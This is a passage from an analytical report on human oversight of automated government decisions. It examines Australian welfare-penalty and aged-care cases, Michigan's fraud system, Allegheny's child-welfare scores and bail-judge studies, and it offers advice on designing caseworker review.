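- the tax authorities regularly check whether the software is achieving its purpose.

German law requires a flagged return to go to an official. At the Household Benefits Office, without in-process review, a flag leads to a suspension. Under the German rule, an official would have received the cleaner's file before she lost any money.

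Officials who open only flagged returns learn how often the software raises a false alarm, but not what it misses. A random sample shows them both. The law does not say how many random cases are sufficient, and it forbids publishing details that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This secrecy is understandable, since tax evaders would like to know the threshold, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the sample is large enough to find anything.

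Tax assessment suits full automation because most of it is calculation. For German administration in general, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

Finland drew a similar line in amendments that took effect on 1 May 2023. Under its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a case automatically if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the case calls for case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For instance, a caseworker could decide whether a claimant had a good reason for a late reply, and the software could then work out the payment and issue the decision. The software must follow rules that people have drawn up beforehand, so an authority cannot use a model that has learned its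 own rules.

A companion law, the Act on Information Management in Public Administration, requires the authority to document the automated process, check its quality and formally decide to deploy it before using it. Finland therefore requires both formal approval of the system before deployment and a person to make the judgement, and meeting one requirement does not remove the other.

The advance assessment is the weak point because, before it has seen any unusual cases, the authority itself decides which types of case need judgement. If an office regards comparing two earnings figures as arithmetic, it would put the cleaner's claim in the automatic group, and she would depend on asking for reconsideration afterwards.

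### "Must" becomes "may"

The law behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework began to require judgement, but the process stayed the same. The framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments, job searches and other tasks required for income support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, which pays benefits, applies the penalties. Someone who reaches the framework's last phase loses one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. After a third, Services Australia cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

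Before each of these penalties, an officer at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, the officer recorded the failure, and for a third failure the software cancelled the payment. This matched the law until 8 April 2022. Until then, the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty once the conditions were met, but an amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may". From then on, someone also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response for that person. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

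When the law changed, nobody changed the software, the guidance or the officers' task. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the system kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and that officers did not consider the question the new law required. The cancellations were unlawful even though officers were involved, because they were still answering the question from the old law.

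The cause was a misunderstanding between DEWR's policy staff and its lawyers. The policy staff believed that the amendment only put existing practice on a better legal footing, and assumed that the lawyers knew how much of that practice was automated. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood their own request, and thought the new wording was never meant to support automated decisions.

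There were several chances to notice:

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2018 | Advocacy groups repeatedly warn that automation could harm vulnerable job seekers | The framework stays largely automated |
| April 2020 | DEWR's IT staff find a fault that keeps people in the penalty phase too long | DEWR misjudges its effect and releases fixes only in August and September 2023 |
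| April 2021 | Services Australia asks what removing "must" will change and calls a meeting "critically important" | DEWR replies that it expects no change to the process, and Services Australia drops the matter |
| 2021–22 | Advocacy groups repeat their concerns to a parliamentary inquiry into the bill | Parliament requires DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework; the secretary does not make one |
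| September 2023 | Outside lawyers, advising on something else, raise the legality of the cancellations | DEWR takes almost six weeks to ask formally for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice | Cancellations continue |
| July 2024 | DEWR concludes that the cancellations may be invalid | It pauses them on 4 July, without a public announcement |

The problem took almost 27 months to detect, measured to the pause. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) reports a total of 985 cancellations, affecting 964 people. Some accounts mistakenly give 9,642 people because the Ombudsman's report prints a footnote mark, 2, directly after 964, and the two run together in copied text.

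The true figure works out at between eight and nine cancellations a week nationwide. A handful of trained officers could have made all of those decisions properly, so cost can't explain why nobody did. A pause would also have been cheap. At the 2025 rates for the main unemployment payment, four weeks of payments for eight people total between A$11,000 and A$14,000. Those people were already living below the poverty line, and the payments were all the government support they had for the month.

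The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it had only a doubt. But it concluded that DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice in March 2024, and that by continuing, DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers. That seems right, because DEWR could have resumed the penalties if the lawyers had turned out to be wrong, but a job seeker who had missed the rent could not undo that. If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, between 110 and 150 of them came after the draft advice.

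Ordinary quality checks were unlikely to find the fault. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, which contained the same mistake. Services Australia checked whether individual decisions had support in legislation, but its staff also believed the automatic step was lawful. Log reviewers who compare decisions with the manual will miss any mistake that is in the manual. This shared defect appeared without any change to the system or the process, so a list of re-approval triggers that covers only new software and new procedures would have missed it. The list also needs to include changes in the law.

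Some of the 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled might have lost them even if a careful officer had decided their cases, and others had found work. Nobody can say how many cancellations a careful officer would have avoided, because no one considered this at the time.

### Repairing the framework

DEWR's problems went beyond one word. After the July pause, the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different provision because they had not got back in touch within four weeks. DEWR paused those cancellations in September 2024 and further penalties in 2025. The consultancy Deloitte, which completed a review in June 2025, could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

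DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) announced funding for human decision-makers, who are to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before anyone reduces or cancels a payment. In August 2026, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would stay paused until these safeguards were in place, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027. DEWR resumed cancellations for failing to get back in touch and suspensions for refusing work on 26 October 2026. It planned to start inviting people to claim compensation that same month, more than two years after the first pause.

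The Digital Protections Framework that Parliament required in 2022 is still not final. It must cover natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR had a draft in 2023, but the secretary held it back after the royal commission into Robodebt reported that July, so that it would match planned rules for the whole government. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and is considering the responses.

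### Australia's search for a general rule

The government has not yet made rules that cover all agencies either. The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, and iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has put the Attorney-General in charge of developing one. In the meantime, agencies have guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. Agencies should consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a power to automate discretion or judgement, and a senior person or body must be ultimately responsible for the results.

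That last requirement determines who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't require anyone to consider the case. Social security law already treated the computer's decisions as those of DEWR's secretary during the unlawful cancellations.

Two bills differ on whether a person must make the decision. In November 2025 the government made a new assessment tool compulsory in aged care, and human assessors could not override the level of support it assigned. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' judgement instead of replacing it. The other bill, to reform disability insurance, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion. iTnews quotes a post in which Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions of this kind would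 be harder to review.

It is also hard to find out where agencies use automation. The Australian information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that four disclosed doing so. Nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill to set one standard for every agency. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to disclose where they use automated decisions and give people a fast right to review. For high-risk decisions, human oversight and the power to override would be compulsory. Chaney argues that the government's own belated fix in aged care covers only results that are "clearly incorrect" and does nothing for people who deal with other agencies.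 The bill needs the government's support to pass because the government has a majority in the House of Representatives.

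## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Putting a person in charge of a consequential step helps only if that person stops some of the software's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency has published figures that seem to show how much difference a person makes. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and penalise people who had drawn benefits dishonestly. MiDAS opened the cases, settled some on its own and referred others to an investigator.

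The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

### Why 85 and 44 per cent do not measure the investigators

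The two groups of cases were different to begin with, so the investigators may not be the reason one group had half the error rate of the other. The software decided some cases alone, using the information it had, and referred others for "further review or action". The agency does not explain what determined which cases were referred. The referred cases may have been harder, or they may have had better evidence of fraud.

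All 62,784 cases had ended in a fraud penalty. The figures exclude any case in which an investigator looked at a flag and dropped it, so the 44 per cent describes only the cases that investigators let through.

Any estimate of how many wrong flags the investigators caught depends on how the referred cases compared with the others. If they were just like the others, 85 of every 100 referred flags were wrong. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44 per cent without dropping any real fraud, the investigators must then have dropped about 73 of those 85, a catch rate of 86 per cent. But if only 44 of every 100 referred flags were wrong from the start, the investigators could have caught none of them and the share of wrong findings would still be 44 per cent.

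The review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved through appeals. People with good evidence are probably more likely to appeal, so these cases may have contained more errors than the rest. But they are too few to explain the gap. Even if investigators had handled all of them and got every one wrong, the investigators' figure would rise only from 44 to 54 per cent.

A finding of fraud requires both an overpayment and an intention to deceive. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. The software had penalised them without establishing intent. They should not have faced a fraud penalty, but the 85 per cent reversal rate is not the share of people who were entitled to their benefits.

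### A mistake the investigators shared

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) explains some of the reversals. By then the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part, and had reversed 6,872 (47.5 per cent). In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a whole quarter.

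Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks when she had no work.

This shared defect accounts for about a third of the staff-handled findings that the agency had re-examined by May. The defect was an agency practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed, so an investigator who followed it would have confirmed the error. Taking more care would not have helped, just as it would not have helped the Australian officers who followed out-of-date guidance.

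Some of the other reversals look more like errors that a reviewer could have prevented by telephoning the claimant first or waiting a little longer. In 15 per cent, the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5 per cent, the information arrived after the decision.

The figures for reversed cases may also include a few people who really were working, because the agency reversed the averaged-wage cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often difficult to get. The division between the groups also changed. The agency put about 28,000 cases in the staff group in May, but only 22,589 by August.

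### Where the 93 per cent comes from

Many readers will have seen a different error rate for the system. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that it reached 93 per cent between 2013 and 2015. That figure dates from December 2016, when the state had reviewed only part of the caseload. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that, in "some of those cases", the state had found it wrong 93 per cent of the time.

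The batch was probably the "more than 20,000" computer-only cases that the agency says it reviewed in 2016. If there were 20,000, and the later total of 40,195 includes them all, the agency reversed about 77 per cent of the rest. The better figure for the reversal rate of findings by computer alone is therefore 85 per cent. The rate for all 62,784 cases, including those that involved an investigator, is about 70 per cent.

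The agency stopped issuing fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and gave every decision to trained staff. This was sensible because the software could not establish intent, but the review does not show how many wrong flags the staff would stop.

Other studies address that question more directly. People often cite them as if they conflict, because "human review doesn't work" can mean either that reviewers almost never override the software or that they override it in the wrong cases. There is also good evidence that reviewers catch gross errors. These findings can all be true because the reviewers worked under very different conditions.

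### A hotline with a broken score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about the family. If the software rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the worker can skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

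For a while, the software got some scores wrong because its database queries returned zeros where there should have been entries, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. It would have been unethical to set this up as an experiment, because workers would have been given false scores on real reports of abuse.

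The workers clearly did not just follow the displayed score. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The investigations tended to support their choices. More than half of the underrated cases they sent for investigation led the county to open a case, compared with 15 per cent of the others in the same band.

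Two years later, the same researchers were more cautious in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They used a regression on 23,626 calls from before and after the launch, and pointed out that the fault had not affected families at random. Families with scores that were too low seem to have been at higher risk than other families with the same correct score. The workers had 70 per cent higher odds of investigating them, and must have been using information besides the score. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference was a response to the error itself.

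Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone acts on a false alarm. The Allegheny workers were good at avoiding errors of omission. Errors of commission are the greater concern for a benefits office that suspends payments, because a wrong flag overstates the case against the claimant. There is less evidence on how well reviewers avoid these errors.

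When the score was too high, workers investigated slightly more often than when it was correct, and those investigations were no less productive. The supervisor flag may have had a stronger effect. Workers seem to have investigated the 41 cases flagged by mistake more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations less often led to anything. With so few cases the estimate is very uncertain, but it is weak evidence that people follow a wrong recommendation more readily when they need permission to depart from it.

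In 2020 the researchers had interpreted the flags more favourably, because workers investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases. Both interpretations can be right, since the workers resisted wrong flags more than correct ones but perhaps still investigated more families than they would have without a flag.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly credit the workers' access to the call itself and to the county's records, where the correct history was still available. The workers had also learned the job before the score was introduced, and the researchers did not know whether people hired later would do as well. HMRC's temporary staff had neither advantage when they suspended Child Benefit using only the travel data.

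The workers corrected cases one at a time, but apparently none of them recognised the fault the cases had in common. The tool showed only a score, not the values behind it. The researchers thought workers might have noticed the zeros if they had seen those values. They also thought workers might have trusted the displayed values and stopped reading the original records, which would have made things worse.

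The workers also kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the score alone would have. After the launch, they investigated 62 per cent of calls about Black children and 53 per cent of other calls. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the figures would have been 66 and 51 per cent if the county had just investigated the calls with the highest scores. The workers followed the score about equally for both groups, and narrowed the gap by considering things the score left out.

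### Judges who override in the wrong cases

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who often override software recommendations. In a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the decision. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of 37,855 cases.

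It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right. Researchers can observe whether a released defendant misses court or commits a new offence, but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so if released.

The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so the researchers could use the behaviour of those defendants to estimate how the ones detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

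On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software, and an estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by picking defendants at random, although the second figure has a standard error of 14 points. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the city had released everyone, which would mean that the defendants the judges kept in jail were less risky than those they released.

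The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the software. Judges' results in the first half of the period had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half, so this was not simply luck. The stronger judges overrode the software about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for serious violence.

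This is strong evidence against assuming that an override improves the decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws the same conclusion from a wider set of studies, which show that people usually misjudge when to depart from the software's advice.

But a judge deciding bail has to forecast behaviour, which no document in the file can settle, whereas the cleaner's caseworker has to check a fact that a payslip can settle. The judges also usually decided from a written report, without speaking to the defendant, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. And the bail software worked as intended. If a fault had corrupted its scores, as happened in Allegheny, the judges' overrides might have looked much better.

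### Clerks who almost never override

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help a person could apply for. About 30 per cent ended up in the third group, and the centres offered them little in practice. Clerks could override the group the software proposed, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

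The clerks mostly lacked the time to consider a profile in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, and accepting the profile left them less to explain. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the software was nearly always right. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

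Albright found evidence of a similar incentive among bail judges, using a natural experiment in which only some cases came with a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. That fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistaken decision if the software recommended it.

The Polish figure of 1 per cent may also leave out some of what the clerks did. They had to match people's open answers to a preset list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk could change the profile by choosing a different option, without refusing a profile. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was only part of a broader assessment, so the national average may not describe either kind of office well. After a ruling by the constitutional court, the government decided to abolish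 the system by the end of 2019.

### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

Experiments help explain why the same person may follow bad advice in one case and reject good advice in the next. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice, but did not seem similarly better at accepting good advice. A caseworker with the same habits would dismiss many wrong flags, but also a fair number of correct ones.

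*'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition helps when the software makes a mistake that seems odd to an experienced officer, but if the officer already suspects the wrong person, the software's error looks like confirmation.

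People may follow advice more readily because it fits a stereotype, which researchers call *selective adherence*. In experiments with predictions about teachers, participants showed no general automation bias, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

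Experiments of this kind leave out the caseload, the supervisor and the consequences, all of which seem to have mattered in Poland. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The field studies are consistent with that conclusion. An agency therefore can't rely on a catch rate from someone else's study and will have to measure its own.

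### How to read an override rate

Most agencies will know their override rate long before their catch rate, because the software can count overrides automatically. In the field studies, the override rate ranged from under 1 per cent to 54 per cent.

| Setting | Override rate | What is known about the overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish job centres | Just under 1% | Clerks had little time and feared their supervisors; nobody has shown how often the profiles were wrong |
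| Bail court, software recommends release | 12% | Most judges' overrides, taken together, did worse than the software |
| Bail court, software recommends detention | 54% | As above |
| Allegheny hotline, supervisor's approval needed | About 34% | Workers departed more often from wrong flags than from flags in general |

The bail court's overall rate of 18 per cent conceals two very different habits, so an agency should at least calculate the rate separately for each kind of recommendation. Even then, the number mixes three things. Let *p* be the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *m* the share of correct flags that reviewers clear by mistake. Then:

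override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *m*

The agency knows the left-hand side of the equation but not any of the three quantities on the right. Suppose four offices each receive 400 flags a week and clear 20 of them, an override rate of 5 per cent.

| Office | Wrong flags | Wrong flags cleared | Correct flags cleared | People who wrongly lose payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
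| B | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 18 | 38 |
| D | 120 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

Office A has fairly good software and excellent caseworkers. Office B is the Household Benefits Office with a catch rate of 50 per cent. The caseworkers in office C clear 5 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the correct ones, so they do no better than if they picked claims at random. The caseworkers in office D never clear a correct flag, but the software is so poor that 100 people a week lose money they are owed.

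A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If the Household Benefits Office corrects its rule on four-weekly pay, the system will raise fewer wrong flags and caseworkers will make fewer overrides, though they are as careful as before. If the office instead doubles their caseload, the rate may fall by just as much because they have stopped reading the payslips.

To tell these situations apart, someone has to work out the right answer for a sample of cases, including those in which the caseworker agreed with the software. Even a small sample can expose the worst offices. Among 50 randomly chosen flags that caseworkers had confirmed, a second reviewer who always found the right answer would expect to find no errors in office A, two or three in office B, five in office C and 13 in office D. Chance could easily hide the difference between B and C, but the cleared flags would reveal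 it, because all 20 were wrong in office B and only two were wrong in office C. Michigan re-examined only the findings that its investigators had let stand, so nobody can calculate the investigators' catch rate.

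## Designing the review step

Employers largely decided which records the Allegheny call workers and the Polish clerks could open, how long they had for each case and what happened to them if they disagreed with the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names two conditions for stepping in: enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong, and enough control to do something about it. HMRC's temporary staff had control but no evidence that could reveal a false match. Australia's aged-care assessors have spoken to the older person and may know that the result is wrong, but they can't change it.

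### Where the review sits

The review should come after the evidence arrives and before any harm is done. At the Household Benefits Office, that means between the claimant's reply and the suspension on day 15. A caseworker who opened the cleaner's file on Sunday night, before she replied, would see only her declaration and the payroll record, which the software has already compared.

This leaves little time to review late answers. If the payslips arrive on day 14, the caseworker has one day to read them. The suspension should therefore wait for the caseworker's decision rather than start on a fixed date.

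The debt on day 45 needs a separate review because it requires different evidence. The office needs good grounds to think that the claimant now earns too much before it suspends a payment, but it has to know what she earned in each past week before it registers a debt. Michigan's use of averaged wages shows the danger of assuming that evidence for a suspension also proves a debt.

Some harm happens too early for a later check to prevent it. The EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search. An officer may review the case and release the suspect, but only after the arrest.

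### Which cases reach a person

Suppose the office's software compares 20,000 claims a week to produce its 400 flags. At 15 minutes a claim, caseworkers would need 5,000 hours a week to read all 20,000. The office needs a rule for choosing which claims they read, and each rule lets different mistakes through.

| Routing rule | Claims reviewed each week | Hours | Wrong flags that nobody sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
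| Adverse outcomes only (every flag) | 400 | 100 | None |
| Flags where the claimant sent payslips | 120 | 30 | 10 |
| The quarter of flags with the lowest confidence | 100 | 25 | Unknown, but probably including the cleaner's |
| A random quarter of flags | 100 | 25 | About 30 |

The first rule protects everyone who stands to lose money. It misses mistakes in the claimant's favor, because no one reviews a claim that the software passed as correct. German tax law therefore also sends a random share of ordinary returns to human review.

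The second row is based on the assumption that 30 of the 40 wrongly flagged people reply with payslips. The other ten may be in hospital or may not have understood the letter. This rule saves 70 hours a week but puts the burden on the people least able to reply. The office could reduce the harm by also reviewing a random tenth of the claims without a reply, which would take seven hours, and telephoning those claimants. If many of them turn out to be entitled, the office will know that a missing reply is poor evidence that a claimant isn't entitled.

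Confidence describes how well a case fits the software's own logic, so routing cases to reviewers by confidence can miss errors, though it may be the most efficient choice for some models. The software would rate the cleaner's case as easy, because her identity number matches the payroll record exactly and another woman's wages put her far above the limit. The EDPS warns that automated systems often can't assess their own limits, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may not hand the case over unless someone has built in a way to do so.

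The EDPS's advice would have a welfare system alert a person whenever income records conflict with declared income. All 400 of the office's flags involve such a conflict, so under that advice the office should start from the first row of the table and justify any departure from it.

Reviewing a random share of flags protects individuals only weakly, since three-quarters of the wrong flags go through unreviewed. But it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the software is wrong, which none of the selective rules can provide.

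### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It used a model that scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score. An official who knew this might have discounted the score or objected to the model. Without an explanation to check, officials could only search the file for something suspicious, and the high score gave them reason to expect it.

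Reviewers therefore need the reason for a flag, but the reason is not enough. In the cleaner's case it would read "payroll record shows higher earnings than declared", which is true even though the record is wrong. An explanation can even lead to worse decisions. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations led to worse treatment choices when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. The reviewer also needs evidence from a source the software did not use, such as a payslip or a telephone call to the employer.

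There is a further choice about order. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, reviewers could record their own decision before they see the system's. The office could set up its screen like this:

1. The caseworker sees the claimant's declaration, payslips and letters, and records what she earned.
2. The screen then shows the payroll record and the reason for the flag.
3. The caseworker decides whether to suspend the payment, and explains any change of mind.

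In the cleaner's case, the caseworker would already have written down the right wages, from one employer, by the time the second employer appeared. The discrepancy would then look like a question about the payroll record rather than, as in the usual order, about the cleaner's honesty. At two minutes a claim, the extra entry adds about 13 hours a week, but it also lets the office count how often caseworkers abandon a correct first judgement after seeing the flag.

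The method has a flaw in an office that reviews only flagged claims, because caseworkers there know that the software flagged every file they see. To hide which claims were flagged, the office would have to mix in claims that the software passed. Reviewing a hundred of those would take another 25 hours a week, but it would also reveal some of the overpayments that the software misses.

### Reasons for agreeing

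The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what officials should do next in an immigration case. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's training manuals, and the *Guardian* described them in November 2024. Officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes to give their reasons, while those who accept it click a button and confirm that other Home Office systems are up to date. The Home Office said that officials review every recommendation.

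If officials must explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation, rejecting always takes longer than accepting. They may well still reject recommendations they disagree with, but a long queue gives them a reason to accept doubtful ones that has nothing to do with their merits. The design also leaves no record of why an official accepted a recommendation that turns out to be bad.

It is easy to create this kind of asymmetry by accident. Even the EDPS paper's advice on training mentions that operators might have to explain why they rejected an output, but not why they accepted one. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which followed in May 2026, goes further and says that every decision should be traceable to its grounds and justification.

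A benefits office can meet that standard with little extra work. Whether caseworkers confirm or clear a flag, they could name the document that settled it and state in one line what it showed. At a minute a claim, this takes just under seven hours a week. A caseworker who confirms a suspension but has no document to name has found a reason to doubt it. Caseworkers may paste the same line into every case, so someone has to read a few of them.

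### How Australia's assessors lost their override

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much government-funded care an older person receives at home. An assessor visits or phones and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. Early guidance said assessors would be able to override the algorithm, but the department removed that option before the tool went live (Liao, *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*).

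Internal documents from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), released under freedom of information law, show that a new edition of the assessors' manual, issued on the eve of the launch on 1 November 2025, limited overrides to short-term programmes and residential care. For ongoing support at home, assessors had to accept the algorithm's result. The department explained that the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each funding level and do not allow a different level.

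The override button stayed in the software, but an assessor who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and, if any broke the guidance, to raise them with the assessor's employer as part of managing its contract. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. Even so, an assessor who knows that the funder is counting overrides will hesitate to make even the permitted ones.

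The department argued for the change on the grounds that people with similar needs should get similar funding. This argument has some weight, because assessors would differ in how readily they overrode the tool, and most of the bail judges in the previous section did worse than the software. But a formula treats people alike only in the respects it measures. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to account for the urgency of their cases. If assessors had been able to substitute their own decisions, with a second person's approval, they could have helped those people while the department corrected the tool.

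To reassure assessors, the department pointed to the more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial that it had used to build the algorithm. Its own consultants, Taylor Fry, had been more careful when they reviewed the trial data. At the time, the department was still considering whether a person should make the final funding decision. The firm called this possibility an important limitation of its opinion, and said it had not examined whether the system would perform well enough without that person. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding.

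The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement for the purpose of subsection 583(6) of the Aged Care Act* (2025) lists funding levels for ongoing home support as automated decisions. In this respect the arrangement is more transparent than many, because nobody has to work out from override rates whether the human involvement is real.

### Changing the answers to change the result

Assessors still influence the outcome through the answers they enter. The software originally locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that, according to training materials from 2026, the assessor can now edit an assessment if the delegate, the official who formally approves it, sends it back. Professor Eagar, a critic, called this a potential workaround that spares the department from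 admitting a problem.

Editing the answers is the right remedy when the assessor has made a mistake, such as recording that someone can climb stairs when she can't, but a bad one when the answers are correct and the result is still wrong. The assessor then has to leave the person with too little care or change the answers until the algorithm produces the right level. If assessors change correct answers, it will look from the department's records as if everyone agrees with the tool, and anyone who later uses those records to improve the algorithm will be working from false data. An open override avoids this because it keeps both the original answers and the assessor's disagreement on record.

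The department could see when delegates challenged the algorithm's outcome, but it doesn't seem to have counted these challenges. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the department's officials could not tell a parliamentary committee how often they happened. The officials did say that assessors carry out about 24 per cent of assessments by telephone, where it is harder to notice what people leave out of their answers.

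That leaves the older person to object. Liao counts 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 per cent of these 224 decisions. People withdrew another 215 requests, 102 had no legal standing, and Liao does not account for the remaining 65. The rate of changed decisions is high, but we can infer little from it about the tool's overall accuracy, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to request a review. They are also a small minority, since the department carried out more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25.

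The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the tool unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. The Ombudsman did not test how often the results were wrong, but recommended a law that would let delegates override a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. According to Liao, the algorithm still determines the funding in that process. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has commissioned an independent review of the tool, due in the first half of that year.

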